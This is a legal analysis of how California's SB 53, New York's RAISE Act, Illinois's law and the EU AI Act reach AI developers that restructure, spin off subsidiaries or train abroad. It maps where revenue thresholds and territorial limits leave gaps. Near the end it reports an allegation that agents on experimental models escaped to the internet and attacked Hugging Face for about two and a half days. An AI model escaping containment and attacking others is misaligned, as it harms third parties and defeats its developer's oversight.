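### The preceding calendar year

Even an N with large sales may escape the heavier duties for a time, because the test uses the previous year's revenue and a company formed in 2027 had none in 2026. Neither law has a rule assigning a transferred business's past revenue to its new owner, so what the business earned inside P remains P's revenue.

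The length of the gap depends on the separation date. The table assumes that N is independent, sells directly to customers and earns $100 million a month from its first day.

| N begins independently | Revenue in 2027 | N becomes large | Time below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $1.2 billion | 1 January 2028 | 12 months |
| 1 July 2027 | $600 million | 1 January 2028 | 6 months |
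| 1 August 2027 | $500 million | 1 January 2029 | 17 months |
| 1 December 2027 | $100 million | 1 January 2029 | 13 months |

Waiting from July to August adds 11 months, because revenue of exactly $500 million is not "in excess of" $500 million and the statutes do not scale up revenue from part of a year. N could train and release several models in 17 months.

The statutes also leave open the date on which two companies must be affiliates. P would normally create N as a subsidiary some months before distributing its shares. If P formed N in November 2026 and distributed the shares in July 2027, N was P's affiliate in the preceding year. A court could therefore count P's 2026 revenue and treat N as large throughout 2027. N would argue that the test covers only present affiliates and that it has none. The wording allows either reading, but the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favours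 closing the gap by counting P's revenue.

P would gain less if it kept the training business and distributed the sales business instead. Its revenue for the preceding year would still be $2 billion, so it would stay large until the following January.

Restructuring can also enlarge the group. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). When SB 53 was still a bill with a $100 million revenue threshold, *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named xAI and OpenAI as the only developers known to meet both its computing and revenue tests. It did not establish whether xAI alone would pass the $500 million threshold. Since the merger, xAI's own revenue hardly matters, because SpaceX's income from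 launches and satellite internet also counts.

The merger may have changed how the state can prove that SpaceX and xAI are affiliates more than whether they are. If Elon Musk already controlled both companies, they were affiliates under common control before February, but the state would have had to prove that he controlled each one. Now it can point to SpaceX's ownership of xAI.

### What N and P would owe

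N becomes a frontier developer only when it begins its own qualifying training run. From then on, its duties depend on its tier.

| Matter | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
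| Safety framework | None required | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Risk from internal use | No regular summaries | Summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Same |
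| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and its management | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
| Safety staff (California only) | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties for these duties | None in either act | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

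An ordinary developer's transparency report contains little about safety. N could satisfy most of the list with the kind of product page software companies already publish. N would not have to say whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, or what the tests found.

The duties that remain are also hard to enforce, because SB 53's penalty section names only large frontier developers. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might still sue N under California's general law against unlawful business practices. In a retaliation suit, once an employee proves that raising a safety concern contributed to the punishment, N must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

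The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections and creates no right for private parties to sue.

P's position changes much less than N's. After giving away the training business, P is still a frontier developer because of its earlier models, and still a large one because of its revenue. So it must publish a large developer's transparency report when it sells access to N's new model. But the report only has to summarize assessments made under P's own framework, and P could say it has none for a model that belongs to N.

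The state would lose the most information before a model's release, because N would not send it summaries of the risks from internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. A group that planned far enough ahead could have N, rather than P, train the group's first qualifying model, and then neither company would be a large frontier developer.

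If N counts as large because of P's revenue, N still owes any penalty itself. Whether P must pay depends on separate rules about when a parent is liable for its subsidiary.

### Ownership disclosure in New York

New York's registration requirement could help officials to find such structures. From 1 January 2027, under section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer's statement must contain:

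- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its principal place of business and each New York office;
- for a privately held developer or one with a privately held ultimate parent, everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who formerly held such a stake in "such owner or its predecessors" in the preceding five years;
- for a publicly traded owner or ultimate parent, everyone who beneficially owns 50% or more of the developer;
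- three contacts, one of whom must answer official inquiries.

Beneficial ownership generally means enjoying the benefits of shares even if another name is on the register, so P could not hide a stake by holding it through a nominee. Apart from the renewal when a model changes owners, the developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed.

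These rules work best when P owns all of N, the arrangement in which P has the least to hide. N is then a large developer, so it must file and name P. In the other two arrangements, N would take the view that it has no affiliates and only $300 million in revenue, and it would file nothing. P would still file if it sold N's models in New York, but its statement lists P's owners, not the companies in which P owns shares, so the 40% stake in N would not appear.

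If P transfers an existing model to N, the statute does not expressly require P's new statement to name the recipient. But the statement must include whatever information the office requires, so the office could ask each large developer to name the buyer of any model and to list its stakes in other developers, shared directors and exclusive licences. The law firm Morrison Foerster also notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the office may add reporting or publication requirements.

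The 50% threshold for public companies is a further weakness. If a public company owns 60% of a developer and a cloud-computing company owns the other 40%, a statement based on the 5% rule would name both owners, but one based on the 50% rule would name only the public company. Both rules seem to apply because the developer is private and its parent is public, so the developer has a reason to choose the shorter list. A public company whose shares are widely held may have nobody to name.

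Officials could still learn something by comparing filings over time. If the two founders were listed in P's earlier statement and are later listed as managers on N's website, the office has grounds to ask who controls N. Journalists and competitors could also notice if a company known to train frontier models was missing from the published list.

### Revenue as a measure of size

The legislature used a revenue threshold to spare small companies the cost of the heavier duties. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the two tiers place stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping basic duties for all. The bill's sponsors started with a threshold of $100 million, which the legislature raised to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it exempted smaller companies, which Anthropic thought were less likely to develop powerful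 models. *More on SB 53* criticizes the law but accepts that an exemption may prevent compliance costs from shielding established companies from new competitors.

Revenue also has a practical advantage, because a company knows last year's sales before it starts a training run but may not know the model's abilities until the run is over.

The main objection is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. *More on SB 53* argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar case to the committee, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They quoted a warning from the expert group Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 that tests based on a developer's size could miss such companies and bring in large firms that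 were only exploring AI. SB 53 can still miss small developers with powerful models, but it largely avoids bringing in firms that are only exploring AI, because a large firm must also train a frontier model before the law applies.

Investment makes the mismatch worse, since money from selling shares is not revenue. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a model with 3×10^26 operations. It would count as an ordinary frontier developer unless one of those investors controlled it and had large revenue. If it used the model only for its own research, it wouldn't even have to publish the basic transparency report. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to write a safety framework, so the argument for sparing small firms is weak for most developers above the computing threshold today. It will become stronger if such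 runs become cheap.

The threshold also gives companies a reason to split up. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports observers' concern that companies might structure their operations to stay below $500 million. *More on SB 53* notes that such thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt companies. P would be doing this if it bought its models from an independent N. It could keep N below the threshold by paying $300 million a year for the models and leaving N to raise the rest of its funding from investors.

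A test based on spending would be harder to escape this way. Under the $100 million computing test in the first version of the RAISE Act, N would have been covered if it had spent $150 million on training frontier models, whatever its revenue and whoever owned it. New York has since dropped that test, but the FRONTIER Act, a federal licensing proposal, has both spending and affiliate tests.

The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions each year and consider whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers". A test based on capital or computing costs would fit that aim at least as well as one based on sales. The department could also propose a definition of control, a date for identifying affiliates and a rule attributing a transferred business's revenue to its new owner. Each would make N's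 position easier to predict.

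## Incorporation, doing business and training location in state law

Training abroad leaves P's group the same size but places the training outside California. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, neither the definitions nor the duties depend on where a developer is incorporated, does business or trains its models. The whistleblower provisions use the words "transacts business", but only to help determine which county's court can hear an employee's request for an injunction.

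SB 53 has no territorial clause, so Morrison Foerster concludes that it "may have extraterritorial application", meaning it may govern conduct outside California. The legislature had included such a clause in AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and, according to a commentary by Sokhansanj, covers generative AI systems made available in California. SB 53's limits come from a presumption that California courts use when they interpret statutes and from two constitutional doctrines. New York's legislature wrote a limit into the RAISE Act itself.

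### New York's three alternatives

The New York State Senate's text limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". Any one of the three satisfies this clause. The Act defines "deploy" but not "develop" or "operate". The first version of the Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), had the same clause.

S's training run in Singapore is not development in New York. However, the words "in part" require only a little development there. The Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's computation, so S could hardly argue that those stages are not development. If five engineers in P's New York office run the reinforcement learning, they develop the model partly in New York, even if every computer they use is in Singapore. Smaller contributions, such as a safety test by a New York contractor, are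 harder to classify. S could avoid the question by keeping everyone in New York off the project.

If S sells access to customers in New York through a website, it probably deploys the model there, although the Act does not specify whether the customer's location or the server's location counts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1525*, part of another article of the same code that covers platforms with addictive features, treats conduct as wholly outside New York if the user is physically outside the state. A court would probably look to the user's location under the RAISE Act too, since S could otherwise serve the whole state from Singapore without deploying anything in New York.

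S could refuse New York customers. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Bradford Newman, a partner at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, mentions withdrawing from burdensome jurisdictions as the alternative to meeting the strictest rules everywhere. But New York has about 20 million people and much of the American financial industry, so losing those customers would cost S far more than complying with the present duties.

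"Operating" is the least certain of the three. In the most natural sense, a model operates where the computers running it are. It arguably also operates where people use it, as when P's staff in Manhattan use an unreleased model that runs in Singapore. AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites and running code, allow an even wider reading. If an agent in Singapore logs in to a New York company's server and changes files there, the state could say that the model is operating partly in New York. "Operating" matters most for unreleased models, because it can apply to a model that nobody in New York helped to develop and nobody has offered for sale.

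| What happens to S's model | Developed in New York? | Deployed there? | Operating there? | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S trains and runs it in Singapore and sells access to New Yorkers | No | Yes, if the user's location counts | Arguably | Very probably |
| P's New York engineers do the reinforcement learning; nobody in New York uses the finished model | Yes, in part | No | Probably not | Yes |
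| P's New York staff use it internally on servers in Singapore | No | Only if P is a third party | Arguably | Probably |
| S publishes the weights, and a New Yorker runs a copy at home | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| S trains it and uses it only in Singapore | No | No | No, unless its agents act on New York computers | Probably not |

The scope clause refers to the model but does not specify who must develop, deploy or operate it. If S supplies the model only to P, and P sells access in New York, the Act applies to the model, and S must report critical safety incidents involving it. The duty to file a disclosure statement is narrower because it depends on what the developer itself does in the state, and S could argue that P, not S, deploys the model. The state's best reply is that S and P are a single person under the Act because they act in concert.

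### Illinois

Illinois put a territorial limit on only one of the duties in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

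The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". Its sections on incident reports and whistleblowers contain no similar wording, and neither do the definitions and transparency duties in an earlier text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

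An Illinois court would probably not read this contrast to mean that the legislature wanted every duty except the filing to apply worldwide. In Avery v. State Farm (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a statute does not apply outside the state unless its express provisions show a clear intent that it should. A limit in one section is only indirect evidence of intent about the others. S would therefore owe duties in Illinois if it sold its model there, but probably not if it trained and used the model only in Singapore.

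### California's presumption

California courts also presume that a statute does not govern events outside the state, but they accept weaker evidence that the legislature intended otherwise. That intention may be express, or a court may reasonably infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

The California Supreme Court applied the presumption in Sullivan v. Oracle (2011). Oracle, a software company then headquartered in California, employed instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked mainly outside California. Three of them sued for unpaid overtime. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California, but it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they worked in other states. The instructors pointed out that Oracle had decided in California to classify them as ineligible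 for overtime. The court replied that the classification was not itself unlawful. Failing to pay the overtime was unlawful, and the agreed facts did not show that this had happened in California.

To use this reasoning, a court must identify the act that violates SB 53. A developer violates the statute by failing to publish or send a document, making a false statement or departing from its own safety framework. The statute does not prohibit any training, so the location of the data centre matters less than it first seems.

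The duty to publish a transparency report is the easiest to tie to California. It arises when a developer deploys a new model, and a developer that gives Californians access deploys the model at least partly in California. The presumption should not prevent the state from applying the duty in that case, even if S did all the training in Singapore.

The safety framework and the summaries of risks from internal use are harder cases, because a large frontier developer owes them even if it never releases a model. The Attorney General could argue that S must send the summaries to an office in California, so the failure to send them happens there. This argument is too broad, because it would let a legislature regulate conduct anywhere in the world by requiring a company to file a form about it, and the presumption would mean very little.

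For those duties, the Attorney General would need evidence that the legislature intended SB 53 to apply abroad. The best evidence is the subject matter, since an escaped model or a biological weapon could kill Californians wherever the developer trained the model. The findings also describe a need to warn the public about the most advanced AI systems, without limiting that need to systems built in the state. The instruction to construe the Act liberally helps a little. But the findings begin with California's own companies and universities, and the legislature could easily have added "wherever located". A court could reasonably decide either way, though courts developed the presumption against extraterritoriality for statutes that, like SB 53, don't specify where they apply.

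### Power over the defendant

Even if SB 53 covers S, a California court can order S to pay a penalty only if the court has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that particular defendant. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution limits this power. California lets its courts exercise it up to that limit, whereas New York's statute lists the connections to the state that qualify, such as transacting business or contracting to supply services there.

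A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, including claims about events elsewhere. In Daimler v. Bauman (2014), Argentine plaintiffs sued the German carmaker Daimler in California over the alleged conduct of its Argentine subsidiary during the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. They argued that the court had jurisdiction because Daimler's American subsidiary did business in California. The US Supreme Court held that general jurisdiction requires a company to be "at home" in the state, which normally means that it is incorporated there or has its principal place of business there. Daimler was not at home in California, even if its American subsidiary's business there counted as its own.

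P is at home in California if its managers run the company from San Francisco. S is at home in Singapore, and neither large sales in California nor P's ownership would make S at home in California.

A state can sometimes obtain general jurisdiction over a company through the company's consent. In Mallory v. Norfolk Southern (2023), a former mechanic from Virginia sued the railway in Pennsylvania, although he blamed his cancer on work in Virginia and Ohio. Pennsylvania requires companies from other states to register before doing business there, and its law treats registration as consent to all suits. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this did not violate the railway's right to due process. California also requires registration for some kinds of business, but its courts have not treated it as consent to all suits.

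Mallory matters more for a licensing law than for SB 53, because a state could require companies, as a condition of a licence, to consent to its courts' jurisdiction and appoint a local agent to receive legal papers. New York's disclosure statement comes close, since it must name a contact for official inquiries, but the Act does not make that person such an agent or treat the filing as consent to jurisdiction.

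Without general jurisdiction or consent, the Attorney General needs specific jurisdiction. The defendant must have chosen to act in or towards California, the claim must arise from or relate to those acts, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant defend the claim there.

The federal appeals court for the western states applied these requirements to an online business in Briskin v. Shopify (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy sportswear from a Californian retailer's website. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, placed tracking software on the phone and used his data to profile him. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else. The court held that a company can aim its conduct at California without singling the state out, as long as its contacts there result from its own choices and are not random or accidental.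 It overruled earlier decisions that required a special focus on the state.

An enforcement suit under SB 53 would normally begin in a state court, which need not follow Briskin, although the decision would carry weight. Few foreign AI companies market their models to Californians in particular, and Briskin removes the argument that almost all of them would otherwise make on that basis.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

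The Commerce Clause of the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against commerce from elsewhere or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. A developer could use this implied limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, to challenge SB 53 even if a court had personal jurisdiction over the developer.

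In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small enclosures. Californians import almost all their pork, so most of the farms that had to change were in other states. The producers asked the Supreme Court to treat state laws as almost always invalid if, in practice, they control business in other states. All nine justices refused. They said the earlier cases the producers cited were about discrimination against other states' businesses.

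SB 53 does not discriminate in that way, because it treats Californian and outside developers alike. After Ross, S could not defeat the transparency report requirement merely by showing that it had to change its practices in Singapore to sell in California.

Ross gives less support to duties that do not depend on a sale. The pork law applied to meat sold in California, but SB 53's framework duty applies even to a developer that sells nothing there. The majority also left room for an older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it. If California demanded risk summaries about a model that S trained and used only in Singapore, S could object on similar grounds. It could also argue that courts examine state burdens on foreign commerce more closely than burdens on interstate commerce, because the country may need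 a single policy towards other nations.

MultiState suggests that the RAISE Act's scope clause could help protect New York's law from such challenges, because the clause excludes models with no connection to the state. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, but a successful challenge would probably not invalidate the whole statute. SB 53 is severable, so a court that found one application unconstitutional could leave the rest in force. A company with engineers or customers in California would therefore gain little if S won.

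A developer could also argue that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits. Six justices in Ross accepted that courts may still weigh the two. Newman takes this view of the state laws, objecting to the prospect of "50 states regulating in 50 different hyper-technical ways". At present the burdens are modest and largely overlap. A developer that meets New York's deadline for incident reports, which Illinois shares, also meets California's longer one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, which makes it hard to argue that they impose conflicting duties. The argument would be much stronger if several states required licences and one approved a model that another refused.

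### Suits and federal action so far

No court appears to have ruled on the territorial reach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The federal government has prepared to challenge state AI laws, but its first case concerned a different statute, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. President Trump ordered a task force for such suits in December 2025, and the Justice Department announced it on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws by 11 March. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's law was the only one named in the president's order.

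xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side. The department alleged that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce. A ruling for xAI on equal protection would therefore say little about whether a state can regulate training in Singapore.

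xAI has also challenged California's AB 2013. Sokhansanj describes its arguments as objections to compelled speech and the forced disclosure of trade secrets, and the Open Markets Institute has joined a brief defending the law on appeal. Those arguments could threaten the reports that SB 53 requires, but they would apply equally to a developer in San Francisco and one in Singapore.

Newman predicted in early 2026 that a federal challenge to the RAISE Act was almost certain, partly because of its burden on interstate commerce. The Act's duties do not begin until January 2027, so his prediction may still come true.

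In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports the company's denial. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so neither dispute depends on how far California's power extends beyond the state.

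A developer with staff in California has little reason to challenge the law's territorial reach, since it would probably lose. One with no presence in the state has better arguments but may prefer to ignore the law and wait for the Attorney General to sue. It could therefore be years before a court decides how far the law reaches.

### A parent that reincorporates abroad

Suppose P's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in H, a new company in Bermuda. H now owns P, which still employs the engineers in San Francisco. P is still the same legal person, so its earlier models still make it a frontier developer under SB 53. H's revenue counts toward the group total. P also continues to sell in New York and Illinois and keeps its duties there.

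California's courts keep general jurisdiction over P because its principal place of business has not moved, and they may gain it over H as well. In Hertz v. Friend (2010), a case about which suits federal courts can hear, the Supreme Court located a company's principal place of business where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. Courts commonly use the same idea for general jurisdiction. If H's directors fly to Bermuda for board meetings but its chief executive runs the group from San Francisco, California's courts probably have general jurisdiction over H too.

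P could instead transfer its own registration to Bermuda and keep its legal identity, including its status as a frontier developer. If it also moved its senior managers, it might no longer be at home in California, but the Attorney General would have little need for general jurisdiction over a company that still trained and sold models there. New York's list of required disclosures does not include a developer's place of incorporation.

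Reincorporation alone therefore achieves almost nothing under these laws. It could be a first step towards moving the managers and engineers, but any change in P's legal position would come from those later moves.

### A subsidiary that trains and sells from abroad

If S trains a model in Singapore and sells subscriptions directly to Californians, SB 53 very probably covers the release. The case for specific jurisdiction is also strong, because S continuously earns money from Californians and usually knows where they are, and a claim that S published no transparency report relates directly to those sales.

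Specific jurisdiction does not automatically extend to everything S does. Suppose S sells one model in California while using a more powerful, unreleased model in Singapore. A claim about the missing report on the first model relates to S's Californian business, but a claim about missing risk summaries for the second has a much weaker connection to that business. The Attorney General might have to argue that the two models belong to one commercial programme, for example because S uses the unreleased model to train the one it sells.

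If S leaves all sales to P, Daimler makes it risky for the state to treat P's Californian business as S's own merely because the companies belong to one group. But S has its own dealings with California if it signs a supply contract with P, sends weights to San Francisco or runs the model on its own servers for P's customers. These contacts are deliberate and continuing, and they concern the same model as the missing report.

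An unrelated distributor would give S more protection. In J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro (2011), a British manufacturer sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer because it had not directed its own business at the state. At most four of its machines had ended up there. S could sell to an Irish distributor that found its own customers, but having thousands of subscribers in California would look much less accidental than having four machines in New Jersey. If S ran the model itself, it would also exchange data with those subscribers every day.

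### A subsidiary that trains abroad for internal use

S is most likely to escape SB 53 if it never releases the model. Read literally, the statute still covers S as a large frontier developer and requires it to provide a framework and summaries of the risks from internal use. But the relevant conduct takes place in Singapore, so California's presumption against extraterritorial application applies, and S has no Californian customers to support specific jurisdiction. The Commerce Clause objection is also strongest here.

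S would have to keep both the model's training and its use in Singapore. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model normally wants its best engineers to use it, and P's best engineers are in San Francisco. If they use the model to write code or design its successor, California can point to use within the state and could then demand information about risks that arise there. S might argue that P is the user and that P did not train the model.

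New York's scope clause leads to nearly the same result. A model that S trains and uses only in Singapore is outside the RAISE Act unless the state succeeds with a broad reading of "operating". If a model is kept out of the United States entirely, moving its training abroad can take it outside state law, but reincorporating P cannot.

This gap matters because an unreleased model can still do harm across a border. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that in July 2026 agents running on experimental models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If agents in S's Singapore laboratory did the same to a Californian company, the Attorney General could cite harm in California. S would dispute personal jurisdiction, saying that it never chose the target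 or aimed anything at the state. Courts developed the requirement of deliberate conduct for defendants who knew what their employees and products were doing, and have not settled how it applies to an agent that chooses its own target.

### A Chinese developer that publishes weights

Suppose Q, a Chinese developer with no American office, trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and posts the weights on a public hosting site. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53, and Q is also subject to the heavier duties if its corporate group meets the revenue test.

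If a Californian downloads the file, part of the deployment takes place in California, which gives the state a reasonable answer to the presumption. Personal jurisdiction is the greater difficulty. The California Supreme Court considered a similar act in Pavlovich v. Superior Court (2002). An industry association had sued Matthew Pavlovich, who had no business in California, because his website published a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs. The court held, four to three, that posting the program on a passive website did not create jurisdiction, even though he knew it might harm the film industry in California.

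Q would rely on Pavlovich, because Q has posted a file that anyone can copy and may receive no payment and keep no record of where the downloads go. The Attorney General would rely on Briskin, but in that case Shopify had a continuing business with Californian merchants and collected data from their customers' devices, and a bare download involves neither. Q's position would weaken if it also sold Californians access to the model on its own servers, charged businesses for a licence or provided them with technical support.

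Q could add a licence term forbidding use in California. People would still download the model, and Q could do little to enforce the term. But the term would help Q argue that it had not sought Californian users, and Q would lose only some commercial customers by adding it.

Under the RAISE Act, Q's open-weight model is operating in New York when someone runs a copy there, so the Act applies even if Q has never dealt with the state. New York's courts may not have power over Q, however, because running the copy is the user's act. The state can't hold the user responsible in Q's place either, because a company that only runs Q's model has not trained it. State law can therefore cover a model that thousands of residents use and still leave the state with nobody to hold responsible.

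### Serving papers and collecting penalties

Before a court can decide a case against S or Q, the Attorney General must properly deliver the legal papers, a step called service of process. Serving P is simple because it has an office in San Francisco. Companies abroad are usually served under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which each member country has an authority that receives foreign papers and arranges delivery. Singapore and China are members. China objects to service by post, so the papers must go through its central authority, which can take many months. A country may refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security.

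The Attorney General might be able to serve S without leaving California. In Yamaha Motor v. Superior Court (2009), a California appeal court allowed plaintiffs to serve a Japanese manufacturer by delivering the papers to its American subsidiary, which handled its business in the state. Although P is S's parent rather than its subsidiary, the same reasoning could apply if P sells and supports S's models in California. Q has no comparable company there.

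The state can collect a judgment only from property it can reach. Suppose a court orders S to pay $2 million for two violations. If P owes S $200 million a year in licence fees, the state can ask the court to direct part of that money to the state. S's dependence on P would make the penalty easy to collect, even though S has no office or bank account in California. If S is self-sufficient and has no Californian customers, the state would have to try to collect in Singapore.

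Foreign courts would probably not enforce SB 53's main remedy, a civil penalty payable to the state. Courts in common-law countries have long refused to enforce another government's penalties, although they often enforce ordinary judgments for damages. Chinese courts enforce some American commercial judgments on the basis of reciprocity, but they are unlikely to enforce a regulatory fine.

SB 53 also allows only the Attorney General to seek those penalties, and Illinois has the same restriction. Customers, injured people and competitors that comply with the law can't sue S for ignoring it. If they could, they could seek compensation, which foreign courts are more willing to enforce than penalties. Employees can sue over retaliation under the whistleblower provisions, but S's safety staff in Singapore would face the same presumption that defeated Oracle's instructors on their work outside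 California.

The Attorney General would therefore have to spend money on a difficult foreign case, with a modest maximum penalty and a serious chance of collecting nothing. New York's office can impose its daily filing penalty after a hearing, without first suing, but it would have the same trouble collecting from a company with no American assets. A licensing law could give officials more leverage over such a company if it also prohibited cloud providers, app stores and business customers in the state from offering an unlicensed model. The state could enforce that prohibition against companies within its reach, and S or Q would need a licence to keep doing business with them.

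## Placing a model on the EU market

California's Attorney General would have to connect S's training in Singapore with the state, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models depend on where the model is sold. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies them to any provider that places such a model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. If P in San Francisco, S in Singapore or Q in China sold a model in Germany, it would have the same duties as a developer in Paris.

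### Providers and the first supply

The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

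These definitions do not refer to the place of incorporation or the location of the data centre. If P's shareholders make a Bermuda company P's parent, P still sells the same model under the same name. If P moves its training to Singapore, P still has the model developed. The group can avoid the duties only by keeping the model off the Union market or by making another company the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these definitions. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A model trained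 with 0.9×10^26 FLOP, just below California's threshold, has used nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market cover almost every kind of release. They include providing the model as a copy on a customer's own servers or through a cloud service, a website chatbot, a mobile app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the Union also counts, and the company that uploads them is the provider even if another company runs the repository.

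Q is therefore a provider if it posts its weights on a hosting site that Europeans can use. California would first have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over Q, whereas the Commission can adopt a decision against Q itself, which Q could challenge in the EU's courts. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be about as hard for the Commission as for California.

### Supply chains that end in the Union

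The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the product built around the model, such as a chatbot or a program for reviewing contracts. One company often supplies the model and another sells the system. The Commission's guidelines address three versions of this arrangement.

Suppose P supplies its model to a software company in Munich. P has placed the model on the Union market and is the model's provider. The Munich company may be the provider of the system it builds, and would then have separate duties for that system.

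If P instead supplies the model to D, a company in Toronto, and D builds it into a legal assistant, the Commission considers the model to be on the Union market once the assistant goes on sale in France. P is still the model's provider, although it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. The Commission reasons that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act.

But D becomes the provider of the model if P has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems intended for the Union.

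The Commission has a good practical reason for this scheme but less support in the Act's wording. When D sells in France, P has not supplied anything in the Union under its own name, so P could argue that it has not placed the model on the market. The Commission could answer that P supplied the model for eventual use in the Union, since its contract with D did not rule that out. The exception for excluded markets is harder to defend, because D neither developed the model nor had it developed. If the Court of Justice rejected both readings, D could sell a system in France that contained a model with no provider.

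### S trains and P sells

When one company develops a model for another and the second places it on the market, the Commission treats the second company as the provider. If S trains a model on P's behalf and P sells it to Europeans under its own name, P is the provider. Unlike in California, it doesn't matter whether P "initiated" the training. P would probably still be the provider if it spread the work over several subsidiaries. When several organizations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, and in a corporate group the coordinator would normally be the parent.

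P can more easily argue that it did not have the model developed if S chose to develop the model, paid for it and later sold P the finished weights. If P builds the model into its own chatbot and sells the chatbot in the Union, P is in D's position, so S is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the Union, in which case P is. The group can choose which of its companies owes the duties, but one of them must. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company with no earlier qualifying model can escape the definition by buying finished weights.

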